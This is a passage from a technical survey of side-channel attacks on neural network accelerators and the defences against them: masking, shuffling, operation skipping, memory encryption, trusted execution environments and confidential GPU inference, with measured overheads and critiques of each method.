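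Boolean masking needs too many random bits to be practical on a large accelerator. At 60 random bits per 20-bit addition, a 256 by 256 grid of MAC units would use 3.9 million random bits every cycle.

ModuloNET avoids most of this overhead by adding with arithmetic shares. It needs 39% fewer lookup tables and registers combined than the first Boolean design and takes about the same time. Its designers tested it with one million traces in each of the two groups.

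In *Hardware-Software Co-design for Side-Channel Protected Neural Network Inference*, Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues attached similar circuits to a small processor based on RISC-V, an open instruction set. Developers can program different networks for it in C, so the layers are no longer fixed in the circuit. A network with 64 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 neurons and ten outputs takes 4,997 cycles without masking and 10,150 with it. Masking roughly doubles the time because the chip's two MAC units, which otherwise handle two different products at once, then handle the two shares of a single product.

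CPA succeeded against the unmasked coprocessor after 6,000 traces and failed against the masked one with a million, so masking increased the number of traces this attack needs by a factor of at least 160. The weights in this test were again −1 or +1. The designers also describe circuits for 8-bit weights, ReLUs and max pooling, but report no measurements of them. Dubey and Aysu had the coprocessor made as a chip in an older 130-nanometre process, but received it too late to include measurements.

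Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan, who attacked the timing of ReLUs in *Leaky Nets*, also worked on a modern masked chip. *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator Securing Model Parameters And Inputs* describes the 28-nanometre chip, which occupies 0.159 mm², runs at 125 MHz and withstood more than two million traces. Masking added 64% to the area and multiplied the energy by 5.5. For a battery-powered sensor, the added energy is a greater problem than the added area, since a battery that would last a year running only unmasked inference would last about ten weeks with masking.

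Masking also works for networks with more precise weights. An accelerator for fixed-point numbers passed a t-test with two million traces and ran up to 38 times faster than masked software. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* (Athanasiou, Wahl and colleagues, 2022) instead protects a program for small processors. This needs no new hardware but is slow. When Dubey and colleagues scaled several designs to the same network, the masked program took almost 20 million cycles, compared with 410,000 to 467,000 for the masked FPGA designs.

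Yamasaki, Yoshida and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation and Evaluation of Arithmetic Masking to Mitigate Side-channel Attacks*, masked an accelerator without changing its circuit. The accelerator was a wavefront array, a grid of MAC units that pass data to their neighbours. They inserted random numbers into both matrices that the grid multiplies. A neuron that should calculate w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ might instead calculate rs + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where r and s are random, so every running sum contains a random amount that the chip has to remove later. The masking adds little delay, and CPA failed with 500,000 traces. But the method seems to hide only the sums. Each multiplier still receives a real weight and a real input, so an attack on the products might still succeed.

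| Design | Hardware | Main overhead | Traces withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dubey and colleagues, Boolean masking | FPGA | 4.7 to 5.4 times the lookup tables, 3% more cycles | 2 million |
| Dubey and colleagues, ModuloNET | FPGA | 39% less area than the first Boolean design | 1 million per group |
| Dubey and colleagues, coprocessor | FPGA | twice the cycles | 1 million per group |
| *A Threshold-Implementation-Based Neural-Network Accelerator* | 28 nm chip | 64% more area, 5.5 times the energy | more than 2 million |
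| Yamasaki and colleagues | FPGA | slight delay | 500,000, CPA only |

These designs lose little accuracy because the shares add up to exactly the value an unprotected chip would calculate. The small loss comes from adapting the network beforehand, by switching to fixed-point numbers or choosing a modulus.

### The claim of protection for 6% more area

In *Information Leakage Mitigation to Protect the Convolutional Neural Networks*, Rajabzadeh and Jahanian (2026) report resistance to first-order attacks with far less overhead. They first attacked a convolutional layer of LeNet on an FPGA, using a power sensor built into the same chip. With all pixels but one set to zero, CPA recovered a 16-bit weight from 20,000 traces. They then tried three countermeasures. XOR masking increased the number of lookup tables by 5%, a masked adder by 6%, and a masked multiplier by almost 9%.

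Their overhead is low because they protect little. The masked adder splits only its outputs into shares. Its gates take a and b as unmasked bits, whereas a properly masked AND gate receives two shares of each. The circuit can then recombine the two shares of the result immediately. The activation function and the comparison of scores remain unprotected.

The XOR method has a more basic flaw. It masks both factors with the same random number and corrects the product with a second XOR, but the straightforward way to calculate that correction uses the unmasked product. The correction depends on both factors and changes with the mask. With factors of 3 and 5, a mask of 1 makes the chip multiply 2 by 4 and get 8, and a mask of 2 makes it multiply 1 by 7 and get 7. The second XOR has to turn both results into 15.

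CPA failed against all three versions with 160,000 traces, eight times the number that had broken the original. But the reported correlations fell only from 0.049 to between 0.021 and 0.038. Chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.0025 with that many traces, so the protected circuits probably still leak. Rajabzadeh and Jahanian leave TVLA and second-order attacks to future work. Their results support the claim that an attack takes more effort, but they don't establish first-order security.

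### Random versions of the weights on an Edge TPU

A manufacturer that buys a finished accelerator can't add masked gates to it. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) defend such a chip, Google's Edge TPU, with hiding instead of shares. They train several versions of each layer's weights so that any version of one layer works with any version of the next, and they add a term to the training loss that pushes the versions apart. At each inference, the device picks a version of every layer at random, so its power use varies even when the input stays the same.

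The Edge TPU can't carry out "if" instructions, so the device multiplies the chosen version by 1 and the others by 0, then adds the products. For convolutions, it has to compute every version and keep only one result. Inference took 2.6 to 5.6 times as long, and accuracy fell by at most 1.3 percentage points.

In a small digit classifier with two versions of each layer, the highest t-value in the second layer fell from 312 to 101 with 100,000 traces. In the first layer, it fell only from 155 to 152, which Kurian and colleagues attribute to leakage of the input. Because t-values grow with the square root of the number of traces, an attacker needs about ten times as many traces to detect the leak in the second layer, roughly 200 instead of 20.

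With eight very different versions, most t-values in the second layer stayed below 4.5, although the highest was slightly above it. This test used only 20,000 traces, and at 100,000 the same leak would produce t-values more than twice as high. A thief also needs only one version of each layer to make a working copy, because the network is trained to work with any combination of versions. Variation between inferences slows the thief down, but each version still leaks whenever the chip uses it.

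### Garbled circuits

HWGN2, which Hashemi, Roy and colleagues presented in 2022, runs a network as a garbled circuit, a cryptographic technique for computing on hidden data. Each wire gets two long random labels, one for 0 and one for 1, and each gate becomes a small encrypted table. Someone who holds one label for each input of a gate can decrypt only the matching output label, without learning which bits the labels stand for. The chip therefore handles random labels throughout, and an attacker can't match its emissions with guessed weights. In general, a garbled circuit is safe for only one input, so each inference needs new labels and tables, created where the attacker can't measure. With 128-bit labels, a basic AND gate needs a 512-bit table. *MACPruning* (2025) lists the method, along with masking, among the defences that work but add significant implementation overhead.

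### Masked chips still answer queries

Masking has no effect on attacks that use only queries, because the chip recombines the shares before it answers and gives the same answer as it would without masking. An attacker can train a copy on those answers as easily as before, and if the device returns precise scores, their slope still changes wherever a ReLU switches. Masking does prevent an attacker from reading the state of each ReLU from the chip's emissions, if the design masks the ReLUs as well as the sums. An attacker who sees only the winning class would then have to rely on queries alone and would need far more of them.

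## Shuffling and skipping operations at random

Unlike a masked chip, a chip protected by hiding handles the true products and sums. These still leak, but noise, balanced circuits or random timing make the leak harder to find. With random timing, the attacker knows that a weight affects the trace, but not when. Hiding usually adds much less overhead than masking, but its guarantees are weaker because an attacker with enough traces can generally overcome it.

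The simplest way to randomise timing is to insert pauses. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) used random delays to conceal how long activation functions take. Attackers of ciphers have learned to recognise such pauses by their shape and cut them out of the traces. Most hiding schemes for weights therefore run the network's operations in a random order or skip some of them.

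### Computing a neuron in random order

A neuron adds up its products, and the total doesn't depend on their order, so the chip can draw a new order for every inference, usually with the Fisher-Yates algorithm. To shuffle four MACs, A, B, C and D, in positions 0 to 3, the chip draws a random number, say 10, and divides it by 4. The remainder is 2, so it swaps positions 3 and 2, which gives A B D C. It then divides a new random number, say 7, by 3. The remainder is 1, so it swaps positions 2 and 1, which gives A D B C. A third number, say 5, leaves 1 when divided by 2, so position 1 keeps its MAC. All 24 orders are practically equally likely.

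The order of the additions doesn't affect an integer result, but it can change the last digit of a floating-point result because the chip rounds after each addition. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100, but 0.4 + 0.4 + 100 comes to 101.

Shuffling hampers CPA in two ways. First, the attacker no longer knows which MACs contributed to the running sum, so they have to predict single products. These are harder to tell apart because many weights, such as 5 and 10, give similar predictions. *MACPruning* reports that this affects 191 of the 256 possible 8-bit weights. Second, the attacker doesn't know when the chip uses a given weight. In a neuron with N inputs, the chip uses that weight at any given moment in only 1/N of the traces, so, as with other irregular timing, the attacker needs N² times as many traces. For 784 inputs, the factor is about 615,000.

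An attacker can do better by summing the readings from all N positions in each trace. The sum always includes the reading for the target weight, but also the noise from every position, so the correlation falls by a factor of √N. The attacker then needs N times as many traces as without shuffling, or 784 times as many in the example.

Shuffling the neurons of a layer as well creates more positions. Brosch, Probst and Sigl, in *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling*, used both kinds of shuffling on a microcontroller. They estimated that an attack on a network with layers of 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million traces. The N² rule gives a similar figure. Ten neurons with 15 inputs each make 150 positions, so a weight that took 2,000 traces without shuffling would take 45 million.

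A variant with less overhead picks only a random starting point and then follows the usual order. The weight in use at any one moment is just as hard to predict as with a full shuffle, but there are only N possible orders, and an attacker who recognises one MAC can work out when all the others occur. Veyrat-Charvillon, Medwed and colleagues studied shuffled ciphers in *Shuffling Against Side-Channel Attacks* (2012) and found that this variant does not improve security much.

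### How the order leaks

The program that draws the random order runs on the same chip and has side channels too. Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues attacked it in *BLACKJACK* on an Arm Cortex-M0+, a small processor with no division circuit. It divides by repeated shifting and subtracting, and the time and power this takes depend on the numbers. The attacker already knows the divisor, because it counts down from N. Ganesan and colleagues recorded divisions in advance and trained simple classifiers on them, which then identified the random number correctly every time from a single trace.

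With the random numbers, the attacker can calculate each remainder, repeat the swaps and put the segments of the trace back in their original order. In the example above, the remainders 2, 1 and 1 are enough to work out the shuffled order, A D B C. The shuffled network is then as easy to attack as an unprotected one.

*Make Shuffling Great Again* keeps the algorithm in software but disguises the remainder. Suppose the chip needs the remainder of 10 divided by 7, which is 3. It multiplies 10 by a secret number, 3, and adds a random multiple of 7, say 14, to get 44. Dividing 44 by 7 leaves 2, which is the remainder an attacker can read. The chip then multiplies 2 by a second secret number, 5, which cancels the first because 3 · 5 = 15, and 15 divided by 7 leaves 1. The product is 10, which leaves the 3 the chip needs. The chip does this last step without division.

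This disguise is weak because the secret numbers stay the same from one inference to the next, so a leaked 2 always stands for the same true remainder. The first remainder alone determines which MAC comes last. An attacker can therefore sort the traces by the first leaked remainder into groups that each have the same last MAC, and apply CPA to each group. The paper doesn't consider this attack. Using new secret numbers for every inference would prevent it but take more time.

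Its experiment is also too small to show much. The tested neuron has seven inputs, so by the N² rule an attack on the shuffled version needs up to 49 times as many traces. CPA recovered a weight from 2,000 traces without shuffling, so it might have needed 98,000 with shuffling. It failed with 10,000, though the weight's sign still leaked.

The disguise adds 4% to the running time of ordinary shuffling for a layer with 100 inputs and 100 neurons, and 0.49% for a layer with 1,000 of each. It also needs memory for two lists as long as the largest layer. Ordinary shuffling has its own overhead compared with an unprotected network. Brosch and colleagues reported 18% on a very small network, and Ganesan and colleagues measured 40% to 271% on seven larger models, with an average of 101%. Ganesan and colleagues drew a new order for every neuron, whereas *Make Shuffling Great Again* draws one per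 layer and reuses it for all the neurons. Reusing the order saves time but gives an attacker more chances to work it out.

### A shuffling circuit

Ganesan and colleagues moved the shuffling into BlackJack, a small circuit inside the processor. It divides a neuron's weights into 16 ranges, each with its own counter. For every MAC, random bits select a counter, the processor uses the counter's value as the next index, and the counter goes up by one. With ten weights and two counters starting at 0 and 5, the order might begin 5, 0, 1, 6.

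The circuit needs neither division nor a list in memory, and a verification tool found no leak in its design. In a Cortex-M0+ chip, it adds 2.46% to the area, 3.28% to the power and an average of 0.56% to the running time. Accuracy stays the same.

CPA only needs enough traces in which the weight is processed at the same moment. By the N² rule, shuffling a neuron's 64 weights multiplies the number of traces needed by 4,096. The attack by Ganesan and colleagues on the unshuffled network took 100 traces, so about 410,000 would be enough, which would take seven minutes to collect at 1,000 traces per second. Shuffling 128 neurons as well would raise this to 78 days. Ganesan and colleagues claim that an attacker would need a trace for every possible order, and they calculate that this would take about 4 × 10⁷⁸ years for 64 weights at the same speed. Their tests used at most 1,000 traces, which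 is too few to settle the matter. In the test with 16 shuffled weights, the rule predicts that an attack that needed 30 traces without shuffling would need 7,680.

The counters also produce a less random order than a full shuffle would. Every counter starts at the lowest index in its range, so a neuron's first MAC always uses one of only 16 weights. In a neuron with 768 inputs, recovering one of these 16 takes about 256 times as many traces as without shuffling, compared with about 590,000 times for a full shuffle. Weights further along in each range are better protected.

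### The finished sum stays in place

Shuffling a neuron's MACs doesn't change the finished sum or its position at the end of the computation. An attacker who can choose the inputs can exploit this by setting every input except the first to zero, which makes the finished sum w₁x₁ + b in any order. The attacker can then apply CPA to the end of the neuron's computation instead of looking for the MAC that uses w₁. The end isn't hard to find, since the traces in *Make Shuffling Great Again* show clear boundaries between neurons even with shuffling.

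Shuffling the neurons makes this attack harder, but how much harder depends only on the number of neurons, not on how many inputs each one has. With 128 neurons, the attacker needs up to 16,384 times as many traces. Deeper layers are less exposed because an attacker can't easily set their inputs to zero.

### Many channels at once

A parallel circuit can hide a MAC among others without any randomness. In *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization*, Zhu, Lin and Zhou rearranged the first layer of three networks on an FPGA. Their circuit takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by weights from up to 32 filters, or channels, at once. The average success rate of a power attack fell from 97.13% to 5.46%. In VGG-16 and MobileNet, the attack ranked the correct weight between 100th and 130th out of 256 candidates on average, about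 what random guessing would give. The attack still succeeded about 24% of the time on LeNet-5, which has only six channels to compute in parallel.

These results apply to an attacker who treats the other channels as noise. The circuit performs the same MACs at the same moments in every inference, so an adaptive attacker could guess several weights together and predict their combined power use. Kraken did something similar on a GPU with 16 inputs that share a weight. The one-page paper reports no adaptive attack. It mentions savings of 83.64% in resources or 83.01% in time, depending on the configuration, but doesn't make clear whether the baseline is the original circuit or a masked one.

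### Skipping unimportant inputs

*MACPruning*, presented at the HOST hardware-security conference in 2025, skips some operations, whereas shuffling performs all of them and adds extra work. For each inference, the chip picks a random set of pixels to ignore and skips the first-layer MACs that use them. The designers fine-tune the network on images with missing pixels so that it still recognises them. They protect only the first layer, because an attacker has to know its outputs before attacking the second.

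Ignoring half the pixels at random reduced the accuracy of MobileNetV2 on CIFAR-10 by five percentage points, from 93.15%. To limit the loss, the designers train a map that marks the most important pixels, and the chip always uses these. In their main configuration, the map marks 40% of the pixels as important, and the chip uses each of the others with a probability of 50%. Three image classifiers lost between 1.6 and 2.7 percentage points of accuracy in this configuration.

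The designers expected the number of traces an attacker needs to grow exponentially from one weight to the next. Suppose the chip uses each pixel with a probability of 50%, and the attacker wants the fifth weight in a sum. Each of the first four MACs may or may not have run, which gives 16 combinations, each with its own running sum. An attacker who predicts the sum for one of them is right in only 1/32 of the traces, since the fifth MAC runs only half the time. By the same rule as for shuffling, the attack takes 32², or 1,024, times as many traces. Each further weight multiplies this by four. Measurements on a Cortex-M4 matched the formula well.

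The growth is exponential only if the attacker uses one combination at a time. *MACPruning* also gives a limit for an adaptive attacker who uses all the combinations in which the same number of MACs ran before the target. The table shows how many times as many traces each attacker needs.

| Weight's place in the sum | One combination | All combinations, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4 | 4 |
| 5th | 1,024 | 28 |
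| 10th | about 1 million | 66 |
| 27th | about 2 × 10¹⁶ | 167 |

The values in the last column grow roughly linearly, at about six times the weight's place in the sum. *MACPruning* treats a factor of 1,000 as secure, which the adaptive attacker reaches at the 160th weight. The first layer of MobileNetV2 has 864 weights, so the designers conclude that less than a fifth of them are exposed. But the layer has 32 filters of 27 weights each, and every filter starts a new sum, so an attacker who can see where a sum starts never has to count past 27. No adaptive attack of this kind existed when the paper appeared, and the designers considered one very difficult to build.

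The defence also saves less work than it seems to. A MAC takes one clock cycle on this processor, and checking whether to skip it takes longer. By the designers' count, random skipping speeds up the first layer only if the chip uses fewer than about 45% of the pixels. At 40%, accuracy falls by seven points. The version with important pixels also has to look up each pixel in a table, and by the same count it is slower than an unprotected layer at every setting. The overhead is still only 0.6% to 2.2% of the whole network's running time in the main configuration, because the first layer is a small part of the network.

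### How Double Strike recovers the weights

In January 2026, Casalino, Méndez Real and colleagues showed in *Double Strike* that an attacker can see which MACs the chip skips. The designers of MACPruning had not released their code, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the description. Their program checks whether each pixel is important. If a pixel isn't, a random bit determines whether the program runs or skips the MAC. The three cases take different paths through the code, so they leave patterns of different length and shape in the trace.

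The attacker slides these patterns along each trace and records the best match at each point, which reveals what happened to every pixel. The attacker then sets the skipped pixels to zero in a copy of the input, so that the running sums are predictable again. Next, the attacker cuts out the segments for important MACs and joins them, so that each weight is at the same place in every trace and ordinary CPA works.

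Casalino and colleagues tested the attack on a Cortex-M4 running a small MLP with five neurons in its first layer. They targeted the second to eighth weights of each neuron, since CPA can't determine the first on its own. Of these 35 weights, 25 were important and ten unimportant. Without the defence, CPA recovered 34 of the 35 from 50,000 traces. With the defence, it recovered only three of the important weights. After the new preparation was applied to the traces, it recovered 24 of the 25 important weights (96%), missing the same one as on the unprotected network. It also recovered all ten unimportant weights, because this processor leaks some information about a weight during the next MAC.

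The experiment made the attack easier than it would be in practice in two ways. For each weight, the researchers assumed that the attacker already knew all the earlier ones. They also chose the important pixels at random, so several came near the start of each sum. In the maps that MACPruning trains, important pixels cluster near the centre of the image, so an attacker would first have to recover a run of unimportant weights. This is probably a minor obstacle, because the patterns show which traces include each unimportant MAC and the attacker can discard the rest. If each unimportant MAC is included with a probability of 50%, the attacker would need about twice as many traces.

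### Is unequal treatment the real fault?

Casalino and colleagues argue that better code would not fix the defence, because its flaw is that it treats important weights differently. They describe a version without branches, which calculates the address of one of two functions and calls it. One function runs the MAC, and the other leaves the sum unchanged. An important MAC then looks like any other MAC that runs, but the chip never skips it. The attacker only has to find the pixels that the chip uses in every trace. An unimportant pixel with a 50% chance of being used in each trace has about a one-in-a-million chance of being used in every one of 20 traces.

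They did not test this version, and their argument is only partly convincing. The two functions still look different in a trace, which is enough for an attack even if all weights are treated equally. If the chip skipped each pixel with a probability of 50%, an attacker who could see the skips would again need only about twice as many traces.

Better code might also hide the skips by first making a fixed-length list of the pixels to use, then processing it in a loop that takes identical steps each time. Skipped MACs would leave no visible gaps, so an attacker couldn't identify the important ones by seeing which are always present. The step that makes the list would need protection, as does the step that draws a shuffled order. Neither paper considers such a design.

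However well the code hides the skips, the most important weights still get the least protection, because they contribute to the finished sum in every inference. An attacker who sets the other inputs to zero and aims CPA at the finished sum needs four times as many traces for a weight that the chip uses half the time, but no extra traces for an important one.

### Why a test of averages can miss the leak

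Shuffling also makes a passed TVLA test less meaningful, because the test compares only average readings. With N shuffled MACs, the difference in averages at any one moment drops to 1/N of its unshuffled size, and the test needs N² times as many traces to detect it. For a neuron with 784 inputs, a leak that shows up after 100 traces without shuffling would take about 61 million with it. A test of normal length will therefore probably find nothing among the shuffled MACs, even if an attacker can read the order and undo the shuffle.

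Mikulec, Breier and Hou (2026), in *Beyond TVLA*, compared TVLA with the Anderson-Darling test, which considers the whole distribution of readings. For two groups of n readings each, it calculates

A² = (n/2) ∫ (F − G)² / (H(1 − H)) dH,

where F and G are the shares of readings in each group that lie below a given level, and H is the share in both groups combined. Suppose one group always reads 10, and the other reads 9 half the time and 11 the other half. The averages are equal, so TVLA finds nothing, but F and G differ between 9 and 11. Dividing by H(1 − H) gives more weight to unusually high and low readings.

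One study tested a neuron with 784 inputs on a Cortex-M4, using the shuffling method from *Make Shuffling Great Again* and a random delay before every multiplication. The two groups of traces differed only in the first input. In the study's original version, from March 2026, TVLA stayed below its threshold with 850 traces per group, while the Anderson-Darling test exceeded its threshold at two readings. These two readings are weak evidence by themselves, because chance would produce about 0.4 such readings on average among the 120,000 in each trace.

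A revision in October provides better evidence. Mikulec and colleagues increased the groups to 25,000 traces and applied CPA at the moments each test had identified. CPA recovered the weight's exponent within 50,000 traces at the moments identified by the Anderson-Darling test. The exponent takes up eight of the weight's 32 bits and determines the weight's size to within a factor of two, but not its sign or exact value.

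The two moments are at the start and end of the neuron's computation, so the result doesn't show that CPA can defeat the shuffling itself. The leak at the end may come from the finished sum, although the random delays should blur it. A tester who relies on averages could miss this leak and pass the design. A more reliable evaluation would compare whole distributions, try to recover the shuffled order from the traces, and use chosen inputs to attack the finished sum.

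## Encrypting weights and isolating the computation

Masking and shuffling protect weights while a chip calculates with them. Before that, the weights sit in storage and memory and travel over wires, where an attacker can copy them directly. Encryption prevents this, but the chip has to decrypt the weights before it can do ordinary arithmetic with them.

### From storage to the arithmetic unit

An edge device stores the weights in flash and copies them into main memory (DRAM). The accelerator then fetches them piece by piece into small on-chip buffers, which feed the MAC units. A manufacturer can keep the weights encrypted until they reach the accelerator, which decrypts them as they arrive.

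Unencrypted memory is easy to attack. Lee and colleagues describe attackers who remove a memory chip and read it in another machine, which works because DRAM keeps its contents for a short time after losing power. Attackers have also read data from on-chip memory, though only on general-purpose processors.

Weights take a longer route to a data-centre GPU. The CPU decrypts them inside protected memory and re-encrypts them for the link to the GPU, which decrypts them on arrival. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, explain that the weights must then be unencrypted in the GPU's memory. On Nvidia's H100, this memory is in the same package as the processor, so there is no exposed bus to tap. Nvidia's security claims don't cover attackers who open the package.

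| Where the weights are | Edge accelerator with encrypted memory | H100 in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | encrypted | encrypted |
| Main memory | encrypted | encrypted |
| Link to the accelerator | encrypted | encrypted |
| GPU memory | – | in the clear |
| On-chip buffers and MAC units | in the clear | in the clear |

Encryption therefore stops neither physical measurements of the arithmetic nor query attacks.

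### Encrypting an accelerator's memory

Secure accelerators typically use the AES cipher in counter mode, according to *SeDA* (2025). For each block of data, the chip encrypts the block's address and a counter with a secret key to produce a pad, a string of random-looking bits. It then XORs the pad with the data. With a pad of 0011, a weight of 5 (0101) becomes 0110, and a second XOR with the same pad restores it. The chip can calculate the pad while it waits for the data, so decryption need not add much delay.

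The chip must never use a pad for two different values. If it also encrypted 9 (1001) with 0011, the result would be 1010. An attacker could XOR the two encrypted values and get 1100, which is also the XOR of 5 and 9. The counter therefore goes up with every write. Weights stay the same during inference and can keep their counter value, but intermediate results need a new value each time they are written. Lee and colleagues note that accelerators follow a fixed schedule, which makes counters much easier to manage than on a CPU.

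Encryption alone doesn't stop an attacker from changing the weights. Flipping the first bit of the encrypted weight 0110 gives 1110, which decrypts to 13 instead of 5. If the model's answers show that the weight has grown, the attacker knows that its first bit was 0. To prevent tampering, the chip stores an authentication code with each block, calculated from the data, the address, the counter and a key. It rejects any block whose code doesn't match.

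These checks add memory traffic because each code covers a whole block, and the chip has to fetch the whole block even if it needs only part of it. If a layer writes its results in blocks of 64 values and the next layer reads 16 values from each of four blocks, the chip fetches 256 values to use 64. Lee and colleagues cite a method that chooses block shapes to suit both layers and improves performance by up to 33%.

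Encryption also has to keep up with an accelerator's memory bandwidth. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) reports that a single encryption engine is too slow, while several in parallel take up too much of the chip. Its design, SeDA, reduces the overhead by 12.26% on a server accelerator and 12.29% on an edge accelerator, with almost no slowdown from integrity checks. Che and Wang (2022), in *DNNCloak*, simulated four image classifiers and found that encrypting all the weights increased memory time by 59%. A network small enough to stay in on-chip memory would avoid most of this delay, because the chip would decrypt its weights only once, at start-up.

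### Trusted execution environments and attestation

A trusted execution environment (TEE) combines encrypted memory with rules that keep other software out. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Protecting a virtual machine is easier for developers, but they have to trust more software. Nvidia's confidential computing mode extends the protected area of a TDX or SEV-SNP virtual machine to the GPU.

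The weights' owner needs to know that a distant machine really has this protection before sending it a decryption key. The machine proves it by remote attestation:

1. The owner sends a random number that is valid only once.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the software it has loaded, called a measurement.
3. The chip signs the measurement, the random number and a new public key. A certificate from the manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
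4. The owner checks the signature and certificate and compares the measurement with that of the approved software.
5. The owner encrypts the weights' key with the new public key, so only the protected software can decrypt it.

The random number prevents an operator from reusing an old report. An Nvidia GPU derives its signing key from secrets built into the chip. One of these is an identity key, burned in at the factory, that only one security processor can read. Much of this system is closed, so Gu and colleagues inferred how it works from driver code, intercepted messages and patents.

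### What confidential computing costs

The overhead depends as much on the software as on the size of the model. All measurements in this table are for language models, and the losses are relative to the same hardware without protection.

| Model | Weights | Hardware | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | one Intel CPU, SGX or TDX | 5–11% | Chrapek and colleagues |
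| Llama 2 | 7 billion | H100 | 4–8% | Chrapek and colleagues |
| Mistral | 7 billion | H100 | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | B200, standard software | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | H100 | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | B200, modified software | under 1% in most load tests | Asad and Grunseid |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | four B200s | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
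| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | eight B200s | about 3% | Asad and Grunseid |

Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, also tested models spread over two CPUs. In those tests, TDX reduced throughput by 12% to 24%, partly because the CPUs encrypt everything they send each other.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, calculate the losses as 17.7% and 21.1% by dividing the difference by the lower, protected speed. Dividing by the unprotected speed, as in the table, gives 15% and 17%. The wait for the first word grew by 21.8% for the smaller model and 27.8% for the larger one.

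Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, explain why small models can lose more throughput in confidential mode. On the B200, the H100's successor, this mode adds about 12 microseconds to each command from the CPU to the GPU. A model with 9 billion weights needed about 185 commands per step of text generation, which lengthened the step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and reduced throughput by a third. The same delay would add only 5% to a step of 45 milliseconds.

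This may also explain why the larger model in Wang and colleagues' test lost more. Qwen3-30B uses only about 3 billion of its weights for each word, so it does less arithmetic than Mistral and fixed delays take up a larger share of its running time. But Wang and colleagues didn't measure the cause.

Most of the 34–39% loss comes from standard software that makes the GPU wait while each new word is copied to the CPU. Asad and Grunseid, who work for Confidential.ai, modified the software so that the GPU could keep working during the copy. The loss of under 1% is for a much larger model than the 8-billion-parameter one, which makes the improvement look larger, and the loss reached 6.5% with some combinations of input and output length. However, they report that the modifications brought the time per word on a single GPU back to its unprotected level.

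With several GPUs, the main overhead is encrypting the traffic between them. This overhead is largest for short answers, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt. On eight B200s, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14% of its throughput with answers of 256 tokens (words or parts of words), but 1% to 4% with answers of 2,048 tokens.

Confidential mode doesn't raise power draw, which falls when the GPU has to wait, but it can raise the energy used per token. Asad and Grunseid also write that the mode doesn't affect energy use, but in their busiest test of the 8-billion-parameter model, power fell from 687 to 543 watts and throughput from 11,137 to 6,805 tokens per second, so each token took 29% more energy. In a test where the GPU didn't have to wait, energy per token hardly changed.

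### Memory traffic reveals the architecture

Encryption hides the data on a memory bus, but not the addresses or whether the chip is reading or writing. In 2018, Hua and colleagues used this information to reconstruct convolutional networks. Che and Wang describe how the attack works. Each layer writes its outputs to memory and the next layer reads them, so the attacker sees a boundary between layers wherever the chip starts reading addresses it has just written. Weights are easy to recognise because the chip only reads them.

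The amount of traffic reveals the size of each layer. In the small image network from the first section, the hidden layer has 784 inputs and 32 neurons. An attacker would see the chip read 25,088 weights, not counting biases, and write 32 outputs. Dividing the number of weights by the number of outputs gives 784 inputs per neuron.

An attacker who sees only encrypted traffic can even work out weights if the accelerator saves time by writing only non-zero outputs. The attacker changes an input until one fewer output appears on the bus. That input is a critical point, and enough critical points determine the neuron's weights relative to its bias.

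Oblivious RAM is a general remedy that constantly moves data and adds dummy accesses so that memory traffic no longer depends on the program, but it slows memory too much for most accelerators. DNNCloak hides only the clues that known attacks use. It splits each layer into as many as 32 smaller ones, keeps a random part of the outputs in a small on-chip buffer, and scrambles addresses. It also adds dummy accesses to pooling layers, which otherwise use memory only a third as often as convolutional layers.

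In simulations, these measures increased memory time by 26% on average. DNNCloak also shuffles the weights within each filter and encrypts only their order. Removing the smallest 40% of the weights as well brought memory time to 14% below that of the original network. This reduction comes from removing weights, which would also speed up an unprotected network, so it doesn't mean that the protection adds no delay.

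The protection is also weaker than its designers suggest. They calculate that splitting the layers of AlexNet, an early image classifier, leaves an attacker with 1.28 × 10¹³ possible structures, but an attacker who suspects a standard design can check whether it fits the traffic instead of trying them all. Shuffling a 3-by-3 filter hides only the order of its nine weights, which remain readable in memory. An attacker using CPA would have at most nine candidates for each weight instead of the 65,536 possible 16-bit values. Che and Wang tested neither of these attacks.

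### When timing depends on the weights

Isolation doesn't hide how long a calculation takes. The timing of some activation functions has already leaked weights from an SGX enclave, and Intel's AMX, a matrix unit built into its server CPUs, has a similar weakness. Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) found in *THOR* that AMX works faster when the numbers it multiplies include zeros. A program with 1,000 AMX multiplications took about 54,000 cycles with no zeros, 46,000 when half the values were zero, and 38,700 when all were.

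The attacker sends an input with zeros in random places, then a second input with the zeros and non-zeros swapped, and keeps whichever takes longer to process. A non-zero value adds time only if it is multiplied by a non-zero weight, so over many pairs, the slower inputs tend to have non-zero values where the weights are non-zero. In 50 minutes, the attack identified which of 64 weights were zero, with no errors. The attacker needed no special privileges, and the researchers report that SGX doesn't prevent the leak.

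The attack doesn't reveal the values of the other weights. At the same speed, checking a million weights would take about a year and a half. The target had only one layer, and in a deeper network the other layers would add to the running time and make the differences harder to see.

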